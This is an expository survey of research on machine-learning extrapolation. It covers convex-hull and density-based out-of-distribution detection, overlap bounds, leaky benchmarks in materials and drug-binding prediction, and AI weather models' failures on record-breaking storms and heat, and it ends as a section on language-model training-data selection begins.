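### Why almost every new point is outside the hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that above about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training points, even if it comes from the same distribution.

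The smallest box around the training points helps to explain why. Its sides run from the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate, and it always contains the hull. With 1,000 training points, a new point from the same distribution has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the range of any one coordinate. If there are 1,000 independent coordinates, its chance of staying in range in all of them is (999/1,001)^1,000, or 13.5%. Most new points therefore fall outside the box because they are slightly extreme in one or a few coordinates. The hull is harder to fall inside than the box, because a point in the hull must also be within range in every slanted direction.

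For points spread evenly through a ball, Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, provide the necessary bounds. In 100 dimensions, only 0.9^100 of the volume, or 0.003%, lies within nine tenths of the radius, so nearly every point is in the thin outer shell. Cut through a new point in this shell with a plane at right angles to its radius. The cap beyond the plane takes up at most

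½ · (1 − 0.9²)^50 ≈ 4 × 10⁻³⁷

of the ball. If the cap contains no training point, the new point is outside the hull, and even a trillion training points would almost certainly leave the cap empty. Gorban and Tyukin calculate that among 2.7 million such points, the chance that every single one is a corner of the hull exceeds 99%.

Real images do not fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. They used small central patches or shrunken versions of the images to vary the number of pixels. The share inside the hull fell exponentially with the number of pixels and became negligible long before they reached full size. They repeated the count with the 512 features that a pretrained network computes for each image, using random subsets of these features:

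| Test images inside the hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Balestriero and colleagues infer that current models are extrapolating and that extrapolation is not necessarily something to avoid. This is true only under the hull definition. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so they lay within the training support, and the result is not evidence about regions without data. If nearly every input is outside the hull, being outside it cannot distinguish the inputs a model handles well from those it gets wrong. They conclude that their results challenge the definition as an indicator of generalisation.

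The hull is more useful when there are few input variables. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, gives the example of a model that recommends treatment for a patient older than anyone in its training set. Engineers also use the hull to limit searches. Software looking for the concrete mixture with the highest predicted strength may settle on one unlike any in the data, where the prediction is wrong. Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, review ways of confining such searches, including the hull and a slightly enlarged hull for when the hull itself is too restrictive. But even with one input variable, the hull can include gaps in the data. If the training patients are aged 20 to 30 and 60 to 70, a 45-year-old is inside the hull but 15 years from the nearest example.

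### Distance to the nearest examples

Whether a point is inside the hull also depends on how one describes it. Suppose 100 training points are evenly spaced around a circle. Their hull is a polygon, and every other point on the circle lies outside it, though by no more than 0.05% of the radius. If one records each point's angle instead of its two coordinates, almost all of those other points lie between two training points and so inside the hull.

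Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) makes this kind of argument against Balestriero and colleagues in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. The outputs of the 128 units in the last hidden layer of a small image classifier may lie on a curved surface with only a few dimensions. To find them, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in these coordinates most test images lay inside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot agrees with Balestriero and colleagues about the geometry of high dimensions but disagrees about which coordinates to use when testing whether an input lies inside the hull.

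With 16 numbers, about half of the test images were inside the hull, which allowed a direct comparison. Distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly, while hull membership had no reliable effect. The evidence comes from small networks and two simple image collections. In one of the four combinations of network and data, where accuracy was poor, some distance measures did not follow this pattern.

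Measuring distance from the training examples flags the 45-year-old, who falls in a gap in the data, but not a point just outside the polygon. However, it counts differences in every feature, including irrelevant ones. For inputs with 1,000 independent features of variance 1, the squared distance between two random inputs averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of 89. Moving one feature five standard deviations from its mean adds only about 25. If the output depends only on that feature, the input is far outside the data in the one respect that matters, but its distance is ordinary. Changing a feature's units from metres to millimetres can also change which examples are nearest.

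### Estimated density

Another approach estimates the training density p_train(x) and flags inputs where it is low. This can also find gaps inside the hull, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that it can fail even if the estimate is exact. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of variable, then in one dimension

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

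so density falls wherever f spreads points apart. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The value 0.1 then has density 0.2 and looks unusual next to 0.9, which has density 1.8. If one records x² instead, every value has density 1. If one records x³, the two densities are 6.7 and 0.74, which reverses the ranking. All three versions contain the same information. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of variables can give each point an arbitrary density.

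In many dimensions, the point of highest density can be very unusual. A normal distribution with 1,000 independent coordinates of variance 1 is densest at its centre, but its samples lie about 32 units (√1,000) away. Some methods therefore accept only inputs whose log density is close to the average for the training data. This test rejects the centre, but its result still depends on the choice of variables used to describe the input.

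Deciding whether an input comes from a new source requires knowing how likely that source is to produce it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the relevant quantity is the ratio p_new(x)/p_train(x). A change of variables multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If the new source is the target distribution, this ratio is the importance weight. Suppose the training inputs follow N(0, 1) and the new ones follow N(2, 1). A detector that flags low training density will flag inputs in both tails, although the new inputs are concentrated on the right. The ratio increases with x, so a threshold on it flags only inputs on the right.

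### Learned features and confidence

Most detectors for neural networks rely on by-products of a classifier trained for another purpose. Some measure how far an input's features in a late layer are from those of the training examples. This ignores irrelevant differences between inputs, but it also misses differences that the classifier's training did not require it to learn. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Because the network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, a random dog picture was farther from the training examples than a random picture of a familiar class just 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

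The team estimated the best possible performance with an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and new images. For photographs of unfamiliar objects similar to those in ImageNet, even the oracle for the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect ranking. Ordinary detectors did worse, partly because most directions in feature space don't help distinguish familiar images from new ones. Keeping only the most useful directions improved the ranking by more than 10 points on average. But the useful directions often differed from one kind of new image to another, so nobody can choose them before knowing what the new inputs look like.

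Other detectors flag an input when the model's confidence is low. Reversion to the optimal constant solution suggests that confidence should fall on unfamiliar inputs. But it can stay high on unfamiliar images, and it also falls on familiar images that show several objects, where more than one label is correct. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

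Measuring uncertainty about a model's parameters does not solve the problem either. This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, but new kinds of input become no less likely. In the team's experiment with such a measure, detection got worse as the training set grew.

### A classifier between old and new inputs

Given a sample of the new inputs, the classifier that estimates importance weights by distinguishing new inputs from training inputs can also test whether the two differ. This test is suitable because the classifier's output estimates the ratio of the two densities. If the classifier does no better than chance on held-out inputs, it has found no difference, although a better classifier might.

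High accuracy is harder to interpret. A classifier trained to distinguish training inputs from new ones can use any difference between them, including ones with no bearing on the original prediction task, such as the make of a hospital's scanner. It can also be highly accurate when the new inputs lie within the training support, if the two sets contain the same inputs in very different proportions.

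The method also works only for the kinds of novel input in the sample. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "other", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly classified bottles and cans as "other", but it often misclassified hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

### What strict overlap demands of rich inputs

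Overlap between the two populations limits how accurate such a classifier can be. Many statistical methods require *strict overlap*, meaning that for some η > 0, the probability that a case belongs to the first population, given its features, always lies between η and 1 − η. With η = 0.1, no set of features identifies a case's population with more than 90% certainty, so no classifier can be right more than 90% of the time.

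D'Amour and colleagues derive what this implies for inputs with p features, and their mathematics applies to training and target inputs as well as to treated and untreated patients. For populations of equal size with means μ₀ⱼ and μ₁ⱼ for feature j,

(1/p) Σⱼ |μ₀ⱼ − μ₁ⱼ| ≤ √(v · B / p), with B = (1 − η/(1 − η)) · ((1 − η)/η − 1)

Here v is the variance in the direction in which the features vary most (the smaller of the two populations' values). For η = 0.1, B is 7.1. If the features are independent and each has variance 1, then v = 1 and the bound becomes 2.67/√p:

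| Number of features | Largest possible average gap between the means, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 2,409 (as in Monedo's loan data) | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 |

With many features, the two populations' means must be nearly identical when the differences are averaged across features. A few features can still differ substantially if the rest have almost the same mean in both populations.

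The bound shrinks because small differences add up across features, as they do in the variance of importance weights. With the earlier shift of 0.3 standard deviations in each of 100 independent features, the best possible guess of which population a case came from is right 56% of the time using one feature and 93% of the time using all 100. The 93% accuracy is already too high for strict overlap with η = 0.1 to hold. A larger sample does not help, because overlap is a property of the populations.

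Medical images, long patient records and documents all have thousands of features, so strict overlap between two hospitals or two archives is a demanding assumption. The bound is weaker when features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. If a few underlying factors account for most of the variation, v grows in proportion to p and the bound stops shrinking. Strict overlap is also more plausible if one assumes that the populations differ only through some summary of the features. For example, if two hospitals differ only in their patients' ages and the consequences of age, strict overlap in age guarantees strict overlap in the full record. The data alone may not be enough to identify which summary is sufficient.

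### Tests that are easier than they look

Researchers often test extrapolation by withholding a whole category of examples from training, but the withheld category may still resemble the rest. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, examined over 700 such tests, in which models predicted a material's formation energy, the energy absorbed or released when it forms from its elements. Each test withheld all materials with a certain element, with any element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or with a certain crystal symmetry. The team used three databases of 76,000 to one million entries each and five models ranging from decision trees to a language model.

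Most tests were easy. When the team withheld one element at a time from one database, a graph neural network explained more than 95% of the variance in 85% of the tests, and boosted decision trees did so in 68%. Most of the models describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table, so magnesium resembles its neighbours even though, by the strict definition, every material containing it lies outside the support of a training set without magnesium. The language model, which received element names as text, performed worst in most of these tests. Boosted trees also did well on a small data set of about 1,200 structures made from the six metals between chromium and copper, explaining 87% to 93% of the variance for a withheld metal, compared with 93% in an ordinary test.

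To check which materials were really unfamiliar, the researchers projected the models' representations onto a two-dimensional map and estimated the density of training examples around each test material.

| Withheld materials | Share inside the training region |
|---|---|
| Containing magnesium | 76% |
| Containing five or more elements | 92% |
| Containing oxygen | 13% |

Other researchers had presented success on materials with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large models. According to the map, this success was mostly interpolation. For oxygen, the graph network explained over 90% of the variance among some materials inside the region, but almost none among those outside it.

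More data improved predictions only inside the region the training data covered. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million hydrogen-free materials raised the graph network's error on materials containing hydrogen fivefold. Its predictions for these materials became systematically too high as it fitted the hydrogen-free ones more closely.

The map can misrepresent which points lie outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight common projection methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others. In the two-dimensional projections, many corners appeared to lie among the others. The shares in the table are therefore uncertain and may be too high. The difference in accuracy between the two groups and the opposite effects of more data are better evidence that the map captured a real distinction.

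### Near-duplicates in a benchmark

A test set can also contain near-copies of training examples. Drug designers use models to predict how strongly a small molecule, the ligand, binds to a protein. They commonly train these models on the PDBbind database and test them on a separate benchmark, CASF. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, compared every training example with every test example. They counted two examples as near-duplicates if the proteins had similar shapes, the ligands were chemically similar and sat in similar positions, and the measured binding strengths differed by at most a factor of ten. They found nearly 600 such pairs, involving 49% of the test examples.

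The team then built a cleaned training set, PDBbind CleanSplit. They removed 4% of the training examples, which either resembled test examples or had the same ligand and a similar binding strength, and a further 7.8% that resembled other training examples. The table shows root-mean-square errors on the 285 examples of the 2016 benchmark, in the same logarithmic units. Pafnucy is an established neural network, and GEMS is the team's own.

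| Method | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar training examples | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| Pafnucy | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| GEMS | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| GEMS without any information about the protein | 1.42 | 1.57 |

Pafnucy's typical error grew from a factor of 11 to a factor of 30. When trained on the original set, GEMS did better without protein data than Pafnucy did with full information after the cleaning. A good score therefore did not require modeling how the two molecules interact. *HonestAffinity* (2026) cites similar drops for several published models on another leak-proof version of the database, where the correlation between predicted and measured binding strength fell by 0.10 to 0.20.

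Removing copies may not explain the whole drop. The filter removed a look-alike only if its binding strength was also similar. Graber and colleagues deliberately kept look-alikes with very different binding strengths in the training set, because they show how a small change in structure can alter binding. But this selects the data on the outcome, and the remaining look-alikes mislead any method that copies the binding strengths of similar training examples.

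A better comparison uses the 144 test examples that had no near-duplicates in the original training set. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.48 after training on the full database and 1.37 after training on CleanSplit. The smaller training set gave better predictions for unfamiliar cases, even though the larger one gave a better score on the whole benchmark. The advantage may differ in size for other models, because the team redesigned GEMS after its first version scored poorly with CleanSplit.

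## Can weather models forecast extremes they were never trained on?

Weather researchers can remove a whole class of events from the training data, such as every strong hurricane, instead of removing near-copies of individual test cases.

Weather suits this kind of experiment because the training record is known. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European forecasting centre ECMWF makes by fitting a physical model to observations. Anyone can check whether ERA5 contains a given temperature or storm strength. A storm stronger than any in ERA5 still obeys the same physical laws as the storms in it. Researchers can also compare AI models with numerical weather prediction, which solves the equations of the atmosphere directly. If it forecasts an event that an AI model misses, the event was predictable.

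A typical AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid and predicts the state some hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to days or weeks. These models are very good on average. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) mention in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. But extremes are rare and barely affect such averages. The hardest cases are "gray swans", events that are physically possible but so rare that the record contains none.

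### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created artificial gray swans. They trained 25 copies of the AI model FourCastNet, five on each of five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They measured a storm's strength by its central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly indicates a Category 3 or stronger storm, and the team counted a storm as Category 5 if it stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

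| Training set | Samples removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | 25%, none with a strong tropical storm | About the same as Full |
| No strong tropical storms | The 25% linked to tropical pressures below 988 hPa | Barely below 980 hPa |
| No strong Western Pacific storms | Those below 988 hPa in that basin | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |
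| No strong North Atlantic storms | Those below 988 hPa in that basin | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |

The test set contained the 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. For each storm, every copy of the model made forecasts from 51 slightly different starting states, for a total of 5,100 forecasts per training set.

When a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the models trained without strong tropical storms predicted the first day's strengthening with some skill, but the predicted strengthening then slowed sharply while the real storm continued to deepen. When a forecast began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, these models predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths in their training data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the Full and random-removal models reached Category 5, while every forecast from the models trained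 without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster using them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

The random-removal models show that the smaller amount of data did not cause the problem. The usual checks would have missed it, because the models trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, the paths of the Category 5 storms, and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms.

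The way the team removed samples may account for part of the failure. FourCastNet's training uses two future time steps of six hours each, so the team also had to remove the two samples before each one below 988 hPa. A storm at 992 hPa stayed in the training set only if its pressure did not fall below 988 hPa in the next 12 hours. This selection on the outcome makes storms near the threshold look less likely to strengthen than they are, which could explain some of the slowdown near 988 hPa. It is a less direct explanation for the forecasts that started from stronger storms, because the training set contained no tropical inputs of that kind.

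Sun and colleagues also asked whether the models failed because they had not learned the physics of storms. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds circling a tropical storm approximately satisfy

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side combines the centrifugal and Coriolis forces. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the Full models violated this balance about as much as those from the models without strong storms. The Full models nevertheless predicted Category 5 storms fairly well, so the violation cannot be the main reason why the others failed. Forcing a model to respect the balance might not help it to predict unseen strengths.

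### Strong storms somewhere else

The models trained without strong storms from one basin, but with strong storms from elsewhere, correctly predicted that every test storm in that basin would strengthen. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, the models trained without strong storms there did about as well as the Full models. This is surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal the location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

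Overall, these models still did worse than the Full models. Sun and colleagues suggest that these models had too few strong storms to learn from. That explanation fits the Pacific better than the Atlantic, because the Western Pacific accounts for about half of the strong tropical storms in the data and the North Atlantic only about 9%.

The training set without strong tropical storms still contained many mid-latitude storms below 988 hPa, but these were not enough for the model to forecast the missing storms, because the two kinds work differently. Tropical storms get their energy from the heat that condensing water releases, while mid-latitude storms get theirs from the contrast between warm and cold air. Tropical storms also have their strongest winds close to the centre, and their winds depend much more on central pressure. A model that learned from mid-latitude storms how wind, pressure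 and temperature develop together would have learned the wrong pattern for the tropics.

The same team applied this idea to a real storm, which flooded Dubai in April 2024 with far more rain than the area had seen in the training period. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts by GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi. The figures are peak 12-hour rainfall, averaged over a 100 by 100 km square around the city.

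| Source | Rainfall |
|---|---|
| ERA5, highest value from 1979 to 2021 | 33 mm |
| ERA5, April 2024 | 60 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | about 41 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 mm |

The paper gives two possible explanations for GraphCast's success: *extrapolation*, in which a model learns from weaker storms in the same place, and *translocation*, in which it learns from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere. The training data contained many mid-latitude storms with as much rain as the Dubai storm, so translocation was possible. Retraining GraphCast without those storms would have been very expensive, so the team instead measured how small changes in the input affected the predicted rain over Dubai. They found that weather from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific had some influence.

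This is weak evidence for translocation, because it shows that distant weather affects a forecast for Dubai, not that training on distant storms improved the forecast. GraphCast applies the same learned operations at every point of its grid, so it could apply what it learned from one region to another even if each forecast used only local weather. The FourCastNet experiment is better evidence because the researchers controlled each model's training data.

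The Dubai forecast is also limited evidence that AI models outperform physical ones, because ECMWF's physical model predicted the event fairly accurately too. ECMWF compared the average rainfall in its physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, with that in an early AI ensemble. The averages were similar in forecasts from 12 April onwards, but the AI ensemble predicted less rain in earlier forecasts.

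GraphCast did much worse on stronger storms of the same type. Sun and colleagues selected the five wettest in the northern mid-latitudes between 2020 and 2023, which peaked at roughly 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data contained a storm of this type that reached 126 mm. Dubai's 60 mm was at the top of the forecast range, so GraphCast could have forecast that storm well and still generally underestimate heavy rain. *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (2026) reports the same tendency in the monsoon. Days with close to 100 mm of rain contribute noticeably to the season's total in satellite data for every region examined, but their contribution is negligible in GraphCast's forecasts one to three days ahead.

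Besides rarity, training with squared error also contributes to this underestimation, because it favours smooth forecasts with low peaks when the location of the rain is uncertain. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls in one of ten grid cells, and nobody can tell in advance which one. A forecast of 10 mm in the wrong cell has a total squared error of 10² + 10² = 200, while a forecast of 1 mm in every cell has an error of 9² + 9 × 1² = 90. The effect grows with lead time as locations become less certain. FuXi's forecasts fit this explanation. One day ahead, it forecast more rain for Dubai than the highest amount in its training data for the city, so the local record was not a strict limit.

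### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Dubai was a single event, chosen because it was remarkable. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each grid cell on land outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the most extreme values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then collected every value from 2018 and 2020 that was more extreme. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so these are not independent events.

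Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models tested, including Huawei's Pangu-Weather, predicted wind more accurately. But HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times, and its advantage was greatest in short forecasts. The results for 2018 were similar.

A record in this test is unprecedented for its place and month, but the value may be common elsewhere or in other months. A record March temperature in Siberia, for example, might be ordinary there in July, or in Spain in March. The AI models' training data therefore included many of these temperatures from other places or seasons, yet the models still underpredicted them. Having a similar value in the training data is evidently not enough to guarantee translocation.

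The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. If a model could never predict more than the old record, its error for a heatwave that broke the record by 3 °C would be at least 3 °C. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI models as behaving as if they had a flexible cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. For cold records, HRES's error hardly changed with the margin. It slightly underestimated the largest heat and wind records, but far less than the AI models did.

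A shortfall that grows linearly with the size of the event does not by itself prove that a model cannot extrapolate. Suppose the outcome is normally distributed and the forecast is its conditional mean, which explains 90% of the variance. The mean forecast is then 3.6 standard deviations above average for events at 4, and 4.5 for events at 5. The shortfall grows from 0.4 to 0.5 even though the forecast minimizes expected squared error. Hogg and Villar found the same shrinkage in predicted stellar ages. It appears here because the test selects cases by their outcome.

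Selecting cases this way can also reward a bad forecaster, because anyone scored only on days when a record falls does best by predicting a record every day. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*, and Zhang and colleagues checked for it in several ways. HRES predicted close to the true number of records, apart from a slight excess of heat records in short forecasts, while the AI models predicted too few. When the researchers adjusted the forecasts of HRES and GraphCast so that both caught the same share of records, HRES raised fewer false alarms.

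The most informative check used only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted to ECMWF's operational data predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors. A forecast that merely shrank towards the mean, as in the example above, should do well on such cases, so shrinkage is unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, this check had far fewer cases and used ECMWF's own analysis of the weather as the truth, which Messori and colleagues warn may favour HRES. Weather station measurements would be a more neutral reference.

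### Where a storm goes and how strong it gets

Each AI model in Zhang's test produces a single forecast, which tends to be smoothed. Newer models produce ensembles of sharp, distinct forecasts. Zhang and colleagues did not test these newer models, but they expect them to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because they learn from the same data.

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three such ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. They scored each ensemble by how much probability it placed around the storm's actual position. For the 2025 season, Google DeepMind's FGN beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms that had enough usable forecasts. A version of GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model, beat the ECMWF ensemble on 78%. FGN was also the best at locating the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure.

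Both models still predicted peak winds that were too weak, whereas the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. A cyclone's path depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare even when the cyclone is. Good track forecasts therefore require little extrapolation, and even the FourCastNet models trained without strong storms predicted tracks about as well as the Full models. Chalumeau and colleagues selected storms that reached hurricane strength and did not withhold any from training, so their results are more about rare storms than unprecedented ones.

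The weak winds may come from errors in the training data rather than gaps in it. ERA5 underestimates the maximum winds of cyclones. DeepMind trained both models, FGN and GenCast, first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's operational analyses, which contain stronger storms, but the storm strengths they predicted remained closer to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove that the initial training on ERA5 caused the bias. The models did learn how wind and pressure vary together. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analyses.

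Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and found the same division in other kinds of weather. AI models tend to be better at predicting where and when an event will occur, and physics-based models at predicting how intense it will be. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States and lowered temperatures by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. AI models predicted its timing and location three to four days ahead better than the operational physics-based models, which moved the front too slowly. But the AI models did not reproduce the sudden drop in temperature. Researchers who studied the event speculate that the AI models had learned how fast fronts usually move. If so, the implicit prior helped them predict the front's typical speed but hurt their prediction of its unusual sharpness.

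This division also suggests a way to combine the two methods. In one study covered by the review, a detailed regional physics model took the large-scale weather around its borders from Pangu-Weather instead of an American physics-based forecast. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, this increased how far ahead the model could usefully forecast where 400 mm of rain would fall, from 3 days to 8.5.

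Almost all tests on record-breaking weather have used models that issue a single forecast. Messori and colleagues found hardly any independent tests of the newer ensembles, and they expect the AI models to improve further.

### Generating storms instead of forecasting them

Engineers who design flood defences need a range of plausible storms, not a forecast of next week's storm. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) presents StormGen, a model built for this purpose. Given the first hours of rain and a description of the desired storm, such as its duration and highest rainfall rate, StormGen generates hourly rainfall maps for the rest of the storm. It was trained on ten years of rainfall data from southeast Texas.

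To test StormGen on unseen extremes, the team drew a boundary around the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall and removed all 96 storm windows beyond it, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data. StormGen then generated 32 continuations of each withheld storm from its initial rainfall. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak. This share did not fall systematically for more severe storms, and many of the generated storms lay beyond the boundary.

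This result differs from FourCastNet's, but StormGen's task was easier in two ways. The researchers prompted StormGen to produce an extreme storm, using a description based on the training data, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the weather alone that a storm would become extreme. The boundary also applied to combinations, so a withheld storm's duration and peak may each have occurred separately in the training data. Tsao and colleagues report no comparable figure for a model trained on all the storms, so it is hard to judge how much removing some of them worsened the results.

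For Harvey, StormGen generated 64 continuations from a single hour of rain. They lasted between 32 and 96 hours and brought rain in repeated bursts, as Harvey did. Over two watersheds north of central Houston, the median 24-hour rainfall was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data, and one continuation in ten exceeded about 460 mm. StormGen was therefore not limited to rainfall below Harvey's. Instead, it overestimated the rain, and the team reports that its storms generally tend to be too long and too wet. They advise using the storms to test flood defences under given conditions, but calibrating them before using them to estimate how often such storms occur.

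The paper also describes an experiment on whether extra storms fill gaps in a short catalogue of floods. These storms are altered versions of historical rainfall patterns, used in place of StormGen's output, so the experiment is not evidence about StormGen.

### Adding simulated extremes to the training data

Reweighting cannot add storms that are absent from the data, so several groups want to simulate the missing extremes with physics-based models. Ordinary simulation is slow because properly studying an event that occurs once in 1,000 years requires at least 10,000 simulated years.

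Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, speed this up by using an AI model to help choose which simulations to continue. They start 400 runs of a simplified climate model called PlaSim. At regular intervals, an AI model trained on 100 years of PlaSim's output forecasts how each run will develop. The algorithm copies the runs that seem to be heading for a heatwave and stops many of the others. The researchers control the selection rule and the algorithm keeps track of the selection, so they can use importance weighting to calculate how often such a heatwave would occur in an ordinary simulation.

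The method gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves in France and the American Midwest, including some that occur only once in tens of thousands of years. It needed about a hundredth of the computation of direct simulation to produce examples of the rarest ones. Extreme value theory, applied to 400 ordinary runs, had up to four times as much uncertainty as this method for events that occur roughly once in 10,000 years. When the researchers used the AI model alone to simulate the weather, it got the frequencies wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. It was still good enough to pick promising runs, because PlaSim simulated the heatwaves themselves and a poor choice of runs mostly wastes computation.

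Another method starts from a real storm and searches for a small change that would have made it worse. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network and lets researchers calculate how each part of the starting state affects the forecast. They took the weather two days before Hurricane Fiona reached Canada in 2022 and adjusted it step by step until the model produced a storm that turned west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The storm's pressure reached 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy.

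The changes were small but not random. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to the same outcome. The search also relied on a mass of air high in the atmosphere that was about as cold as the record lows for that time of year. Hakim and Agrawal emphasise that their method does not estimate how likely such a storm is, and that the model's grid is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane.

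Both papers suggest using the simulated events as training data, but neither retrains a forecasting model on them. Training on simulations of warmer climates is also largely untested, according to Messori and colleagues. The best evidence that added extremes would help is still the FourCastNet experiment, in which training on strong storms from other oceans greatly improved forecasts for the basin that lacked them. Those storms came from ERA5, however, and a model trained on simulated storms could learn the simulator's errors, much as FGN and GenCast may have learned ERA5's weak winds.

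## How does the selection of training text shape a language model?

Sun and colleagues knew exactly which storms they had removed from FourCastNet's training data. The developers of a language model know much less about what their corpus lacks, because other people do much of the selecting first. A web page enters the corpus only if someone writes it and puts it online, a crawler (a program that collects web pages) fetches it, and the developers' filters accept it. The developers then remove copies and decide how often to repeat what remains.

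If these steps act independently, the amount of training text from one kind of page is proportional to

(number of pages that exist) × P(crawled) × P(passes the filters) × (average number of repeats)

Small differences in how likely pages are to be kept multiply across selection steps. If two kinds of page start out equally common, but one is half as likely as the other to pass each of three steps, it ends up one-eighth as common. A model trained on the remaining pages learns these proportions as its implicit prior. If any step removes every page of one kind, the training data has no examples of it, so overlap fails for that kind.

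### From the web page to the crawl

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that filtered versions of Common Crawl made up over 80% of the training text of GPT-3 and Llama. Widely used versions include C4, FineWeb, and FineWeb-Edu, which is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational.

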